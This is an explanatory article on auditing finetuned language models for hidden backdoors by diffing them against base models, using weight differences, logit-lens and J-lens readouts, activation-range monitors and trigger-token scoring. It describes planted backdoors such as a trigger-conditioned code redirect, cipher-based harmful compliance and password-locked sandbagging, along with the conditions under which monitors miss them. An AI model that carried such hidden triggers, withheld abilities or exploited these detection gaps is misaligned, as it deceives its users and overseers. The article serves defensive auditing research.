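# Detecting hidden skills in a finetuned model by comparing it with its base model

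## What is compared, and what a hidden skill is

Model diffing is the study of what finetuning changed inside a language model. Finetuning is further training of an already trained model, called the base model, on a smaller set of examples. Companies use it to fit a general model to a particular job. When somebody has to decide whether to trust the result, the finetuned model is the one in doubt.

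Suppose a team uses a small language model to write code. The team trusts the base model and pays a supplier to finetune it, with a short brief to improve its code for web requests and change nothing else. The supplier sends back an updated model, which writes good code on every task the team tries. The team does not know that the finetuning data also taught the model a hidden rule. Whenever a prompt mentions "the Beech trial", the model writes code that contacts a host ending in `.invalid` instead of the `.test` host named in the task. In a deployed coding assistant, a redirect like this could leak data to an attacker. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, built dozens of small models with this redirect to see whether a reviewer could catch it. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when something in the input switches it on, and its trigger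 is the phrase, topic or format that switches it on.

The team still has the base model, so it can ask what differs between the two.

### Weights, activations and scores

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it fits as the next token. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The program then picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

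A model's weights are numbers set by training, and afterwards they stay the same whatever anyone types. Activations are the numbers the model computes from its weights and an input, so they differ from prompt to prompt. Most of the weights are in large matrices, which the model applies layer by layer. At each token, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by an output matrix with one row per vocabulary token, which gives a score for each possible next token. Bulut started from Gemma 3 270M, a tiny model by current standards, with 18 layers, a residual stream of 640 numbers and a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens.

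Finetuning comes in two common forms. A full finetune can change every weight in the layers. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the base weights alone and trains two thin matrices beside each weight matrix that it adapts; the model then adds their product to the original. Either way, the auditor can write the change to a matrix as

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}}.$$

A full finetune can change all 409,600 entries of a 640-by-640 matrix. A rank-8 LoRA adapter for the same matrix has only 10,240 trainable numbers, and the resulting ΔW can act along at most eight independent directions.

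An auditor can compute the weight difference ΔW without any input text, and usually starts with its singular directions, the directions along which it acts most strongly. An auditor can also run both models on the same text and subtract their residual streams at a given layer and token to get an activation difference. Comparing the models' next-token probabilities doesn't require access to the internals of either one. A crosscoder, a sparse dictionary trained on both models' activations at once, is meant to separate the concepts the models share from those that only one of them has.

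### The logit lens

A direction in weight space or an activation difference is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody can read it as it stands. The logit lens is the simplest way to turn it into words. It takes a vector from the middle of the network and treats it as if it had already reached the end:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

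Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, norm is the model's final normalisation and $W_U$ is its output matrix. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the auditor reads the most probable tokens. A difference between two models can replace $h_\ell$, and the ranked list is then a token readout of what changed. If finetuning made a model turn every conversation to whales, a good readout has "whale" near the top.

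*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains that the logit lens assumes a middle layer stores a concept along the same direction the concept will have at the output. This can fail because only the last layers have to line up with the output matrix. Earlier layers can use whatever direction suits the next computation, and the layers in between may rotate or mix it. The paper cites Belrose and colleagues, who found logit lens readouts unreliable in early layers and useless on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. A list of meaningless tokens is therefore poor evidence that nothing changed. A newer decoder, the J-lens, first multiplies the vector by an estimate of its average effect on the final layer, which accounts for some of the computation the logit lens skips.

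### Three hidden skills

A hidden skill is something a finetuned model can do, or no longer refuses to do, that ordinary tests do not show. Three kinds matter most here.

One hidden skill is the use of a learned cipher. Someone finetunes a model to read and write in a cipher, and then to answer harmful requests written in that cipher. In plain English, the model behaves as before and still refuses harmful requests. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) covers nine such models. Their training examples were either harmless or encrypted, so a person checking the data might find nothing to object to.

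Another hidden skill is the loss of refusals. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, cite earlier work in which finetuning a model on harmless data and ten examples that gave it a new identity was enough to make it answer arbitrary harmful questions. If a model always complies, any test that includes harmful requests will reveal the change, so only a team that tests just for usefulness would miss it. A model that stops refusing only when a trigger appears can pass the safety test too.

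The last is a skill that the model withholds. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* introduced the standard example, a model that shows certain abilities when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitates a much weaker model. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, trained more such models because developers and regulators rely on capability tests, which can underestimate what a model can do.

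In nearly all of this research, the people looking for the behaviour, or their colleagues, also planted it. Their test models are mostly small and narrowly finetuned, which may make the methods look more effective than they are. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found strong traces of the training topic in narrowly finetuned models, even on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the finetuning data removed most of these traces.

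### New abilities and unlocked ones

Finetuning can teach a model something that the base could not do. It can also bring out an ability that the base had and never showed. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that the two may look identical beforehand, since a base model that fails a task may lack the skill or may merely not display it. They propose to separate the cases by how much information the training had to supply:

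$$\text{EDL} = (c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n) - n\,c_{\text{final}}$$

Here $c_i$ is the model's loss on the $i$-th of $n$ training examples just before it trains on that example, which equals the number of bits needed to send the correct answer to somebody who has the same model. The finished model's average loss on fresh examples is $c_{\text{final}}$, so the second part is the number of bits needed to send the answers to $n$ fresh examples using that model. The remainder is the predictive information that training moved from the data into the weights. If the loss drops sharply after an example or two, the remainder is small, and the model probably already had the ability before training.

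*Bits That Count* reports, across several model families and kinds of task, that unlocking an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example are enough. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap. The size of a weight change is therefore a bad guide for auditors to how much behaviour it released.

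Much of the older literature suggests that finetuning usually reworks abilities the base model already has. According to *TuCo* (2025), a 2024 study by Jain and colleagues found that finetuning on synthetic tasks formed "wrappers" over pretrained abilities, usually in a small part of the network, and that a little more finetuning easily removed these wrappers. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a dominant view that finetuning with demonstrations mainly elicits what the model learned in pretraining. The evidence it lists includes successful alignment with about a thousand examples and output changes that mostly affect stylistic tokens.

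Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, ran a more direct test. When a model writes an answer, it looks up vectors that it stored when it first read each token, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole prompt for every new token. This store is called the KV cache. Loos and Eberle trained LoRA finetunes for 12 behaviours in three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, then had the unmodified base model write answers using the finetuned model's cache. Habits such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests carried over well. Dispositions carried over to a large degree. After finetuning on bad medical advice, one model gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. Its base never did so by itself, but did so 4.8% of the time with the finetuned model's cache. Practical skills such as extracting records into a fixed format or parsing sentences into trees mostly did not transfer,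 though converting Georgian and Hungarian spelling to pronunciation partly did.

If the base model can produce a behaviour with its own weights when given the finetuned model's cache, it already had the machinery for that behaviour. A failure to transfer is less informative, because it shows only that the changed weights are needed while the model writes. Loos and Eberle also found that models finetuned at higher learning rates, or with full finetuning, seemed to rely less on their cache, so the clear split between habits and skills may be partly a result of using LoRA at low learning rates.

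The kind of training also matters. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied nine pairs of base models and reasoning models made from them. They let the base model write, and used signals from the reasoning model to decide when to nudge it towards a step such as checking a result. This hybrid recovered about 76% of the reasoning model's advantage on mathematics problems when the reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, but only 11% when it was trained on demonstrations, here another model's worked solutions. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches when to use existing abilities, and that demonstrations install new ones. The conclusion about demonstrations is less secure, because the low score could also mean that a handful of nudges was too crude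 to bring out abilities the base model already had, and recovery rose to 15 to 20% for the larger models trained on demonstrations. Still, the backdoors that Bulut planted and the attacks that Egler and colleagues collected were also trained in with demonstrations, so finetunes like these may add abilities that the base model lacked.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that conclusive evidence for the reworking view "remains elusive". Later results support it as the usual case, though some trained skills are exceptions.

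Subtracting one model from the other cancels whatever they share, which limits what any comparison can reveal in the common case. Suppose a base model contains the knowledge of how to pick a lock but refuses to explain it, and finetuning removes the refusal. Both models hold that knowledge in the same weights, so the difference between them contains the change from refusing to explaining, and little or nothing about locks. A cipher is probably a mixed case, because an invented code is new to the model but the content of the encoded answers is mostly old. An auditor might find traces of the code and still not know which topics the model will now discuss in it.

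### Why ordinary tests miss a conditional behaviour

A backdoor has a trigger condition and an effect, and a test shows the effect only if the input meets the condition. Bulut counted a model as backdoored only if it followed the hidden rule on at least 95% of prompts with the trigger and on at most 2% of prompts without it. Such a model would look normal on a thousand ordinary coding tasks. The team also can't test every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 262,144 tokens gives about 69 billion two-token phrases, and a trigger can be longer. It can also be a topic or a reference to events after the model's training data ends.

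Tests that use ordinary requests miss ciphers in the same way. Egler and colleagues put standard harmful requests to a set of maliciously finetuned models, and the models appeared relatively safe. Several were badly compromised when the requests took the form that each attack required, such as the right encoding.

Comparing weights is attractive mainly because the weights that produce the effect are in the suspect model whether or not anyone types the trigger. Bulut treats this as a reason to try the approach but says it does not prove the approach better than running the model. Activations and output probabilities are less direct, and they help only if the planted behaviour leaves some trace on inputs that lack the trigger.

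### Who holds what

A provider that finetunes models for its customers is in the best position to make the comparison. In the process described in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the customer uploads a file of at least ten examples and receives the name of a finetuned model to call. The provider has the training data, the base model and the suspect model, the same access that Egler and colleagues gave their auditor. As of March 2025, Microsoft screened customers' training data for harmful content and then tested the finetuned model for harmful responses before allowing deployment. The customer may have much less access. Microsoft does not let customers download models they finetune for its serverless service, so they cannot compare any weights.

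OpenAI is closing its finetuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations new to finetuning lost access on 7 May 2026, inactive ones lost it on 2 July, and the remaining customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already finetuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, so they will still need auditing after the service closes.

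A team that downloads a finetuned model, or buys one as in the opening case, has the weights of that model and its base but not the training data. It may also have a brief describing the purpose of the finetuning. With enough computing power, the team can finetune the base model on clean examples to learn what a normal change looks like, as Bulut assumes. An outside auditor may lack even the brief. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume roughly this level of access, with the weights of both models but no knowledge of the trigger, the planted behaviour or the data.

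All of these positions depend on a trusted base model. If the base model already has a backdoor, the finetuned model inherits it, and the comparison doesn't reveal it because both models have it.

### Four questions

An auditor who compares two models has several questions, and a method that helps answer one may not help with the others.

Every finetune changes something, so only an unexpected difference from the base model suggests a hidden skill. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts as their backdoored models, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger just as high in a control model as in the backdoored one, so the ranking showed that the phrase was in the finetuning data, but not that it did anything.

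To be useful, the comparison has to identify the specific change, which in the opening case is that the code replaces `.test` with `.invalid` in the host. With only a risk score, the team would not know what to look for in code it has already shipped.

The summary of the weight change that Bulut gave to reviewers cannot show which input triggers the hidden skill, because a script computes the summary from single tokens and none of its rows includes a condition. A team can reject a model without knowing the trigger, but it needs the trigger, or a lucky guess, to demonstrate the behaviour to the supplier.

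A hidden skill isn't always harmful. Bulut also trained models with hidden rules that do no damage, such as renaming a variable when a certain phrase appears. The redirect to `.invalid` is also harmless if the team is moving its services to that domain and asked the supplier for the redirect. The weights are the same whether or not the team asked for it, so only the brief shows which case applies.

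## Reading learned behaviour from the weight difference

The weight difference contains as many values as the model has weights, so an auditor has to decide which parts to examine and how to interpret them.

### What a changed matrix adds

Each layer of a language model has two parts. Attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron) processes each token by itself. Both parts compute a vector of intermediate numbers, the hidden units, then multiply it by one last matrix and add the product to the residual stream:

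$$h' = h + W_{\text{attn}}\,a, \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + W_{\text{down}}\,m$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer, $a$ holds the hidden units of the attention part, and $m$ holds those of the MLP. Petrowitsch and colleagues call these last two matrices writers, since a layer can change the residual stream only through them. They call the layer's other matrices readers, since those take the residual stream as input.

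If finetuning changed a writer by ΔW, the suspect adds an extra vector, ΔW times the hidden units, on top of what the base model's matrix would have added. The singular value decomposition splits this change into separate pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots, \qquad \Delta W\,m = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot m)\,u_i$$

Every $u_i$ and $v_i$ has length 1, and the strengths $\sigma_i$ run from largest to smallest. The right singular vector $v_i$ is a pattern over the hidden units, and $v_i \cdot m$ measures how well the current activity matches it. The layer adds the left singular vector $u_i$ to the residual stream, multiplied by this match and by $\sigma_i$. The left singular vectors with the largest strengths are therefore the main things the finetuned layer learned to add. They are also easier to interpret than the right singular vectors, which are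 patterns over hidden units with no words attached. The left singular vectors have the same coordinates as the residual stream, which the model turns into words at the end.

A toy model with two hidden units and a residual stream of two numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose finetuning changed one writer by

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For hidden units $(m_1, m_2)$ the extra vector is $(3m_1, 4m_1)$, or $5m_1$ times $(0.6, 0.8)$. So ΔW has a single singular direction, $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, with strength 5 and input pattern $v = (1, 0)$. To read $u$, the auditor takes its dot product with the output vector of each token in a vocabulary of three:

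| Token | Output vector | Score for u | Score for −u |
|---|---|---|---|
| whale | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | −1 |
| the | (1, 0) | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| sorry | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 0 |

The finetuned model learned to write "whale", but "the" also scores fairly well, only because its vector happens to point partly the same way. Real readouts contain many such words.

The last column is there because the decomposition does not fix a sign. Flipping both $u$ and $v$ leaves their product unchanged, so a program may return $(-0.6, -0.8)$ instead, which puts "sorry" at the top of the list even though the change has nothing to do with apologies. The sign of the effect on the model's output depends on the input, so an auditor has to read both ends of the list. For example, the layer raises the score of "whale" by 10 when $m_1 = 2$ and lowers it by 10 when $m_1 = -2$.

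It isn't obvious that the strongest directions should carry the behaviour somebody planted. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, offer an argument from the simplest possible training run, in which a matrix trains on one example over and over and its input $v$ is always the same. Each step of gradient descent subtracts the error signal at the output, $g_t$, times the input, scaled by a learning rate $\eta$. After $T$ steps the total change is

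$$\Delta W = -\eta\,(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_T)\,v^\top,$$

which has one singular direction, the accumulated correction. Real finetuning uses many examples. But the examples that install a backdoor share a trigger and call for the same kind of answer, so their corrections should pile up along a few directions, while those from unrelated examples partly cancel. Earlier work pointed the same way. Jain and colleagues found in a 2024 study of safety finetuning that activations changed most along the top singular vectors of the weight difference, and Ilharco and colleagues had shown in 2023 that adding or subtracting a whole weight difference strengthens or weakens what the finetune taught.

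The argument gets weaker as the planted examples become a smaller part of the training data. In the full finetunes that Zhong and Raghunathan made for their own tests, half of the 1,252 training examples contained the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues used a share between 20% and 50% in their backdoored models. They warn that a few poisoned examples in a large, legitimate finetune could leave the backdoor below the top directions, but they did not test how small the share can get. A supplier who improves a model's code and also slips in a small hidden rule would be in that untested range.

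### Watching the traffic

Zhong and Raghunathan use the left singular vectors to monitor a finetuned model for unusual inputs. For each layer, they take the weight differences of the two matrices that write to the residual stream and keep the 20 strongest left singular vectors of each, which gives 40 directions per layer and 1,280 for a model with 32 layers. They then run the finetuned model on ordinary traffic. At every token, they compute the cosine similarity between each direction and the activation, which ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between the two vectors. The lowest and highest values seen so far form the normal range for that direction. If any token of a new input gives a value more than 0.01 outside a direction's range, the monitor flags the input and widens the range to include the new value.

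The monitor keeps separate ranges for the user's text and the model's own text, because the model reacts differently to them. It leaves out the last three layers for numerical stability.

With more than a thousand ranges to violate, false alarms look like an obvious problem, but a short calculation puts a limit on them. Take one direction and $n$ harmless inputs that all come from the same kind of traffic. The newest is as likely as any other to have the highest value, so it exceeds the old maximum with probability $1/n$, and it falls below the old minimum with probability $1/n$ too. For $t$ directions the chance of at least one false alarm is then at most about

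$$\frac{2t}{n}.$$

With 1,280 directions this is $2{,}560/n$, or 26% after 10,000 inputs and 5.7% after 45,000. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 256,000 inputs. The measured rates were much lower. In the backdoor tests, Zhong and Raghunathan set the ranges on about 45,000 conversations from two public collections, WildChat and UltraChat, and the monitor then flagged 0.2 to 0.7% of the held-out ones. The bound is higher partly because it adds up the risks of all directions as if each raised its false alarms on different inputs, whereas one odd conversation probably sets off several at once. It also ignores the tolerance of 0.01. But the bound assumes that future harmless inputs will resemble past ones, so a company that opens its product to a new group of users should expect a burst of alarms.

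### What the monitor caught

The backdoors in the main test all make Llama 2 7B comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. Some were installed with LoRA adapters, some by full finetuning, and the rest by reinforcement learning on poisoned human feedback.

| Training | Trigger | Triggered completions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | one rare word | 100% |
| LoRA | three words together | 100% |
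| LoRA | any one of three words | 67% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 100% |
| Full finetune | one rare word | 100% |
| Full finetune | two words together | 100% |
| Full finetune | either of two words | 93% |
| Poisoned feedback | one string | 99.8% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise these results as 93 to 100% across nine setups, which leaves out the 67%. They suspect that the monitor did badly there because two of the three trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in ordinary conversations, so the ranges already included them. When they trained a new model with three rare strings, the share of triggered prompts that the monitor caught before the model began to answer rose from 27% to 53%. But the total was still only 70% when the monitor also checked the answers, so common words can't be the whole explanation.

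The monitor's 93% detection rate is an average over 15 snapshots taken during training, and it understates how well the monitor works once the backdoor has formed. All the misses come from the snapshots at steps 100 and 200, before the backdoor formed at around step 250.

The paper's appendix includes weaker results. Zhong and Raghunathan first made their full finetunes with an existing dataset that was small and of uneven quality, and the resulting models often wrote incoherent text. On those models, the monitor flagged 99% of completions when the trigger was a single word, but only 56% when it was two words together and 73% when it was either of two words. The same kinds of backdoor in the same base model were much easier to catch when the training data was better, but an auditor can't control the quality of an attacker's data.

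The models with poisoned feedback are the most convincing part of the test, because their weight difference contains ordinary safety training as well as the backdoor. In one of them, a single direction separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. It was only the twelfth strongest direction of its matrix, so an auditor who kept the top few would have missed it. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried a simpler detection method on these models, which measures how far apart the two models' activations are on each prompt and flags the largest distances. With the threshold set at 2% false positives, it caught between 11.5% and 97% of triggered requests, depending on the model. In the worst case, it flagged 72% of harmful requests without the trigger, a far higher share than of those with it. Safety training had also moved the activations on harmful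 requests, and a single distance can't distinguish that change from the backdoor's effect, while separate directions can.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tested the monitor on models that other researchers had finetuned to forget something. It flagged 91% of completions about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and 95% of harmful requests in a model trained to scramble its internal state on such content. It flagged only 36% for a model trained to forget hazardous biology and computer security. The test was also somewhat generous, because they removed conversations about the forgotten topic before setting the normal ranges, which an auditor who doesn't know the topic can't do.

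These models also made it possible to check whether the directions do anything. When the monitor raises an alarm on direction $u$, the auditor can delete that component from the activation $a$ and let the model continue:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a - (a \cdot u)\,u$$

In the hazardous-knowledge model, deleting the directions raised accuracy on a biology test from 31.2% to 56.2%, compared with 63.7% before the unlearning. This required making the alarm sensitive enough to go off on 8.5% of harmless inputs. The model with scrambled internals complied with 82% of harmful requests when the deletion was combined with a prewritten compliant opening; the opening alone had no success. Deletion worked less well on the Harry Potter model, which recovered the name of the series but credited the books to R. L. Stine. In two of the three models, the directions helped suppress the content, and deleting them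 restored much of it.

### Auditing released models

The same ranges can also be used for an open-ended search. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected the conversations at both ends of every range. GPT-5.1 then read ten from each end and wrote a label of at most ten words describing what they had in common. A keyword search of the labels found differences between the models. Qwen had 26 labels that mentioned emoji, while OLMo had one and Llama had two. Mathematics or formulas came up in 5.3% of Llama's labels, 2.1% of Qwen's and 1.5% of OLMo's. Prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, came up in five labels for Qwen, three for OLMo and one for Llama, a finding that nobody seems to have documented before.

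Some of this held up when Zhong and Raghunathan checked the models' behaviour. On 50 requests where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in half of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. OLMo's training data is public, and it does contain a small number of examples about Midjourney. Politics made up 1.7 to 3.7% of the samples they drew from that data, but no OLMo label mentions it. They say that a topic's presence in the data may not be enough to change behaviour. That may be right, but the label would also be missing if the method had overlooked a change.

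The labels are a weak point. Many describe only where a conversation broke off, such as "highlighted tokens are trailing punctuation or whitespace". For one Llama direction, two of the ten conversations, including the most extreme one, were about Chinese political doctrine, but the ten-word label omitted politics because the other eight were about something else. A label would also omit a planted behaviour that shows up in one conversation out of ten.

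The search depends on having the base model. Zhong and Raghunathan repeated the test on the five models with poisoned feedback, but decomposed the finetuned model's matrices without subtracting the base model's. The monitor still caught every triggered completion in two of the models. It caught fewer than half in two others and only 7% in the last, where the false-positive rate was about 10%, so random alarms at that rate would have caught more. They attribute the erratic results mainly to noise left over from the model's random initial weights. Subtraction removes that noise, along with everything the model learned before the finetune.

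The monitor has a more basic limitation for a team that has to accept or reject a model before using it, because it can only flag inputs it sees. If nobody mentions the Beech trial in the traffic, no activation moves along the direction that the hidden rule added, and the model passes. The monitor would be more useful after deployment, where it might stop the first triggered request before the model answers, though it might not stop the second because the first would have widened the range.

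### Decoding a direction without any traffic

Petrowitsch and colleagues drop the traffic and read the directions themselves. They keep the four strongest left singular vectors of each writer and put each one through the base model's output layer, as in the toy case:

$$s(\pm u) = \pm\sqrt{d}\;W_U\,(g \odot u)$$

Here $d$ is the length of the residual stream, $g$ holds the fixed factors by which the final normalisation scales each coordinate, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $W_U$ is the output matrix. The formula applies the logit lens to a weight change. It needs no prompts and no second model to write labels, and it can in principle expose a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

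The weakness of the logit lens carries over, since later layers may change a direction before it reaches the output. Suppose that in the toy model the later layers rotate every vector by 90 degrees, and that finetuning taught a middle layer to write $u = (0.8, -0.6)$. Read directly, $u$ scores 0.8 for "the", 0 for "whale" and −1 for "sorry". An auditor who checks both signs finds "sorry" at the top of the other list and may conclude that the finetune changed the model's refusals. But the rotation turns $u$ into

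$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ -0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is "whale" again.

In a real model the later layers are not a fixed rotation, and what they do to a vector depends on the text. The J-lens replaces them with an average. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed it at Anthropic to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words. They consider a tiny nudge to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The nudge shifts the final layer's vector at that token and, through attention, at every later token $t'$. The matrix that converts small nudges into the resulting shifts is called a Jacobian, and the J-lens is its average over tokens and over a thousand ordinary texts:

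$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, so that later layers pass everything through unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens. To read a weight difference, Petrowitsch and colleagues replace $u$ with $J_\ell u$.

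The method depends on averaging Jacobians across texts. Gurnee and colleagues explain that the Jacobian for a single text mixes the model's general tendency to express a concept with how it uses that concept in that text, and that averaging keeps mostly the general tendency. The tuned lens, an earlier alternative, trains a map for each layer to match the model's final output. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes that the J-lens instead comes from the model's own computation, without training for any decoding goal.

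Computing the matrices is slow, since every text requires a separate backward pass through the network for each coordinate of the residual stream, but it only has to be done once per base model. Petrowitsch and colleagues always use the base model's lens, which an auditor can reuse for every later finetune of that model or, for popular models, download. However, this lens cannot reflect changes that finetuning made to the later layers. And because the lens is averaged over ordinary text, it could miss a direction that later layers treat differently only when the trigger is present.

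### Cleaning up the average

The J-lens is noisy even on ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues found its readouts largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of a model's layers, and in the last few layers the readouts become predictions of the next token, so the useful layers are those in between. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) attributes part of the noise to averaging over pairs of tokens. A small change at one token has a large effect at only a few positions, mostly its own and a handful of special ones, so most pairs add little except noise. The paper proposes building the lens from only the strongest pairs.

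Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, filter in a different way. Their J++-lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters of similar ones, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and then combines the averages:

$$J^{++}_\ell = w_1 J_{\ell,1} + w_2 J_{\ell,2} + \dots + w_E J_{\ell,E}$$

The version that Petrowitsch and colleagues used has eight clusters per layer. The weights $w_i$ come from questions with an unspoken intermediate step. For example, to answer how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, a model must first get to "heart", so a good lens should show "heart" in the middle layers. Clusters that give poor readouts get small or negative weights. Ayonrinde and Lindsey note that the weights mostly serve to remove bad clusters. They also adopt a change from the *R-lens*, another variant of the J-lens, that alters the backward pass so that fewer errors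 build up on the way to the early layers. The result is still one matrix per layer, so an auditor can swap it in without changing anything else. The labelled questions are unrelated to backdoors, and fitting the lens doesn't require knowing the trigger.

For weight differences, the cleaning seems to matter more than the basic idea. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested all three decoders in 12 settings on backdoors they had planted in a 4-billion-parameter model. One backdoor makes the model mention whales in its answers. In the typical layer, the best whale-related word ranked 48th with the logit lens, 7th with the J-lens and between 2nd and 3rd with the J++-lens. But an auditor doesn't know which layer to trust and has to combine them, and in the combined list the word ranked 28th, 43rd and 1st, respectively. The J-lens did worse there because it had pushed up the same irrelevant tokens, such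 as "s", "t" and "for", in layer after layer, and together they outranked the whale-related words. The J++-lens beat the logit lens on the combined list in all 12 settings. These are single training runs on one model, so small differences in rank mean little, but the difference between 28th and 1st is large.

The J-lens may also work less well on some models than on others. *J Lens*, a post on LessWrong, reports a failed replication on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, even after refitting on 150 texts. This measure somewhat favours the logit lens, because the J-lens averages over everything the model might say later, not just the next word. Still, anyone auditing a model as small as Bulut's should check that the J-lens gives sensible readouts on the base model before relying on it to read the weight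 difference.

### What the word lists leave out

A readout can only contain single tokens, such as "whale" or "hate", but the planted behaviour may be a habit that no single token describes. When a backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests, the best Petrowitsch and colleagues could look for was refusal vocabulary, such as "sorry" and "illegal", which also ranks high in a model merely trained to refuse more. The redirect in the opening case is easier to detect because it replaces one visible string with another. If "invalid" ranked near the top, the team would have a specific string to search for in the code it has received.

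The lists also cover only changes to the writers, so they carry no signal if finetuning changed only the readers. They also never include the condition that triggers a behaviour. For the hidden rule about the Beech trial, the left singular vectors hold only the text that the model writes once the rule applies. The matching right singular vectors do depend on the trigger, but they are patterns over hidden units, which no lens can turn into words. The readers are more promising because their input is the residual stream itself, where the trigger appears as an ordinary token.

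## Reading the trigger from the weight difference

If finetuning trained a model to detect a word, some of its readers must now respond differently to that word. An auditor can search for the word by measuring how much finetuning changed the readers' response to each token in the vocabulary.

### Scoring every token

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, turned this idea into a test that never runs the suspect. A reader multiplies its input by a matrix. If $x$ is the vector that a token brings to the reader, then $\Delta W x$ is the difference that finetuning made to the result, and its length shows how large the difference is:

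$$s_\ell(k) = \text{average of } \|\Delta W\,x_\ell(k)\| \text{ over the readers in layer } \ell$$

Here $k$ is a token and $x_\ell(k)$ is its vector at layer $\ell$. Khilar scores the attention readers and the MLP readers separately.

At the first layer, a token's vector comes straight from the embedding table, which holds one starting vector per token, but earlier layers have changed that vector by the time it reaches later ones. For each token, Khilar therefore runs the base model on five neutral openings, such as "In the year", followed by that token, and averages the vectors that reach each reader. Running the base model is safe because the auditor trusts it, and the job takes under 15 minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. In a test on 12 backdoored models, some with frozen early layers, the averaged vectors led to the right word for all 12, compared with eight for the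 plain embeddings.

### Removing what every finetune changes

The raw ranking is unreliable. When Khilar scored all tokens in two unrelated clean finetunes of the same base model, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.78. Finetuning tends to change a given base model along the same directions regardless of the data, so tokens that lie along those directions score high each time.

To correct for this, Khilar uses a handful of clean finetunes. One of them takes the place of the base model in the subtraction, so ΔW is here the suspect minus a clean finetune. Five others form ten pairs, and the same score computed on each pair shows what is normal for a token when neither model has a backdoor. The standardised score is

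$$z_\ell(k) = \frac{s_\ell(k) - \mu_\ell(k)}{\text{sd}_\ell(k)},$$

where $\mu_\ell(k)$ and $\text{sd}_\ell(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score over the clean pairs. Suppose "the" scores 5.0 in the suspect and "ledger" scores 3.0, so that "the" leads the raw ranking. If the clean pairs average 4.8 for "the" and 1.0 for "ledger", with a standard deviation of 0.4 for both, then "the" is only 0.5 standard deviations above normal and "ledger" is 5 above.

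Khilar takes each token's highest standardised score across layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The program discards punctuation and tokens shorter than three letters, then returns the highest-scoring token that remains. The clean finetunes don't need to be trained on the same task as the suspect model.

Khilar says the method recovers nothing without standardisation, but the paper's appendix reports some successes with the raw score. In an earlier version, the raw score found a trigger token in 11 of 12 models made from SmolLM2-360M and in all three made from Qwen2.5-0.5B, but in none of the six made from GPT-2-medium and Pythia-410m. An auditor can't know in advance whether the raw score will work on a given base model, so standardisation is still necessary.

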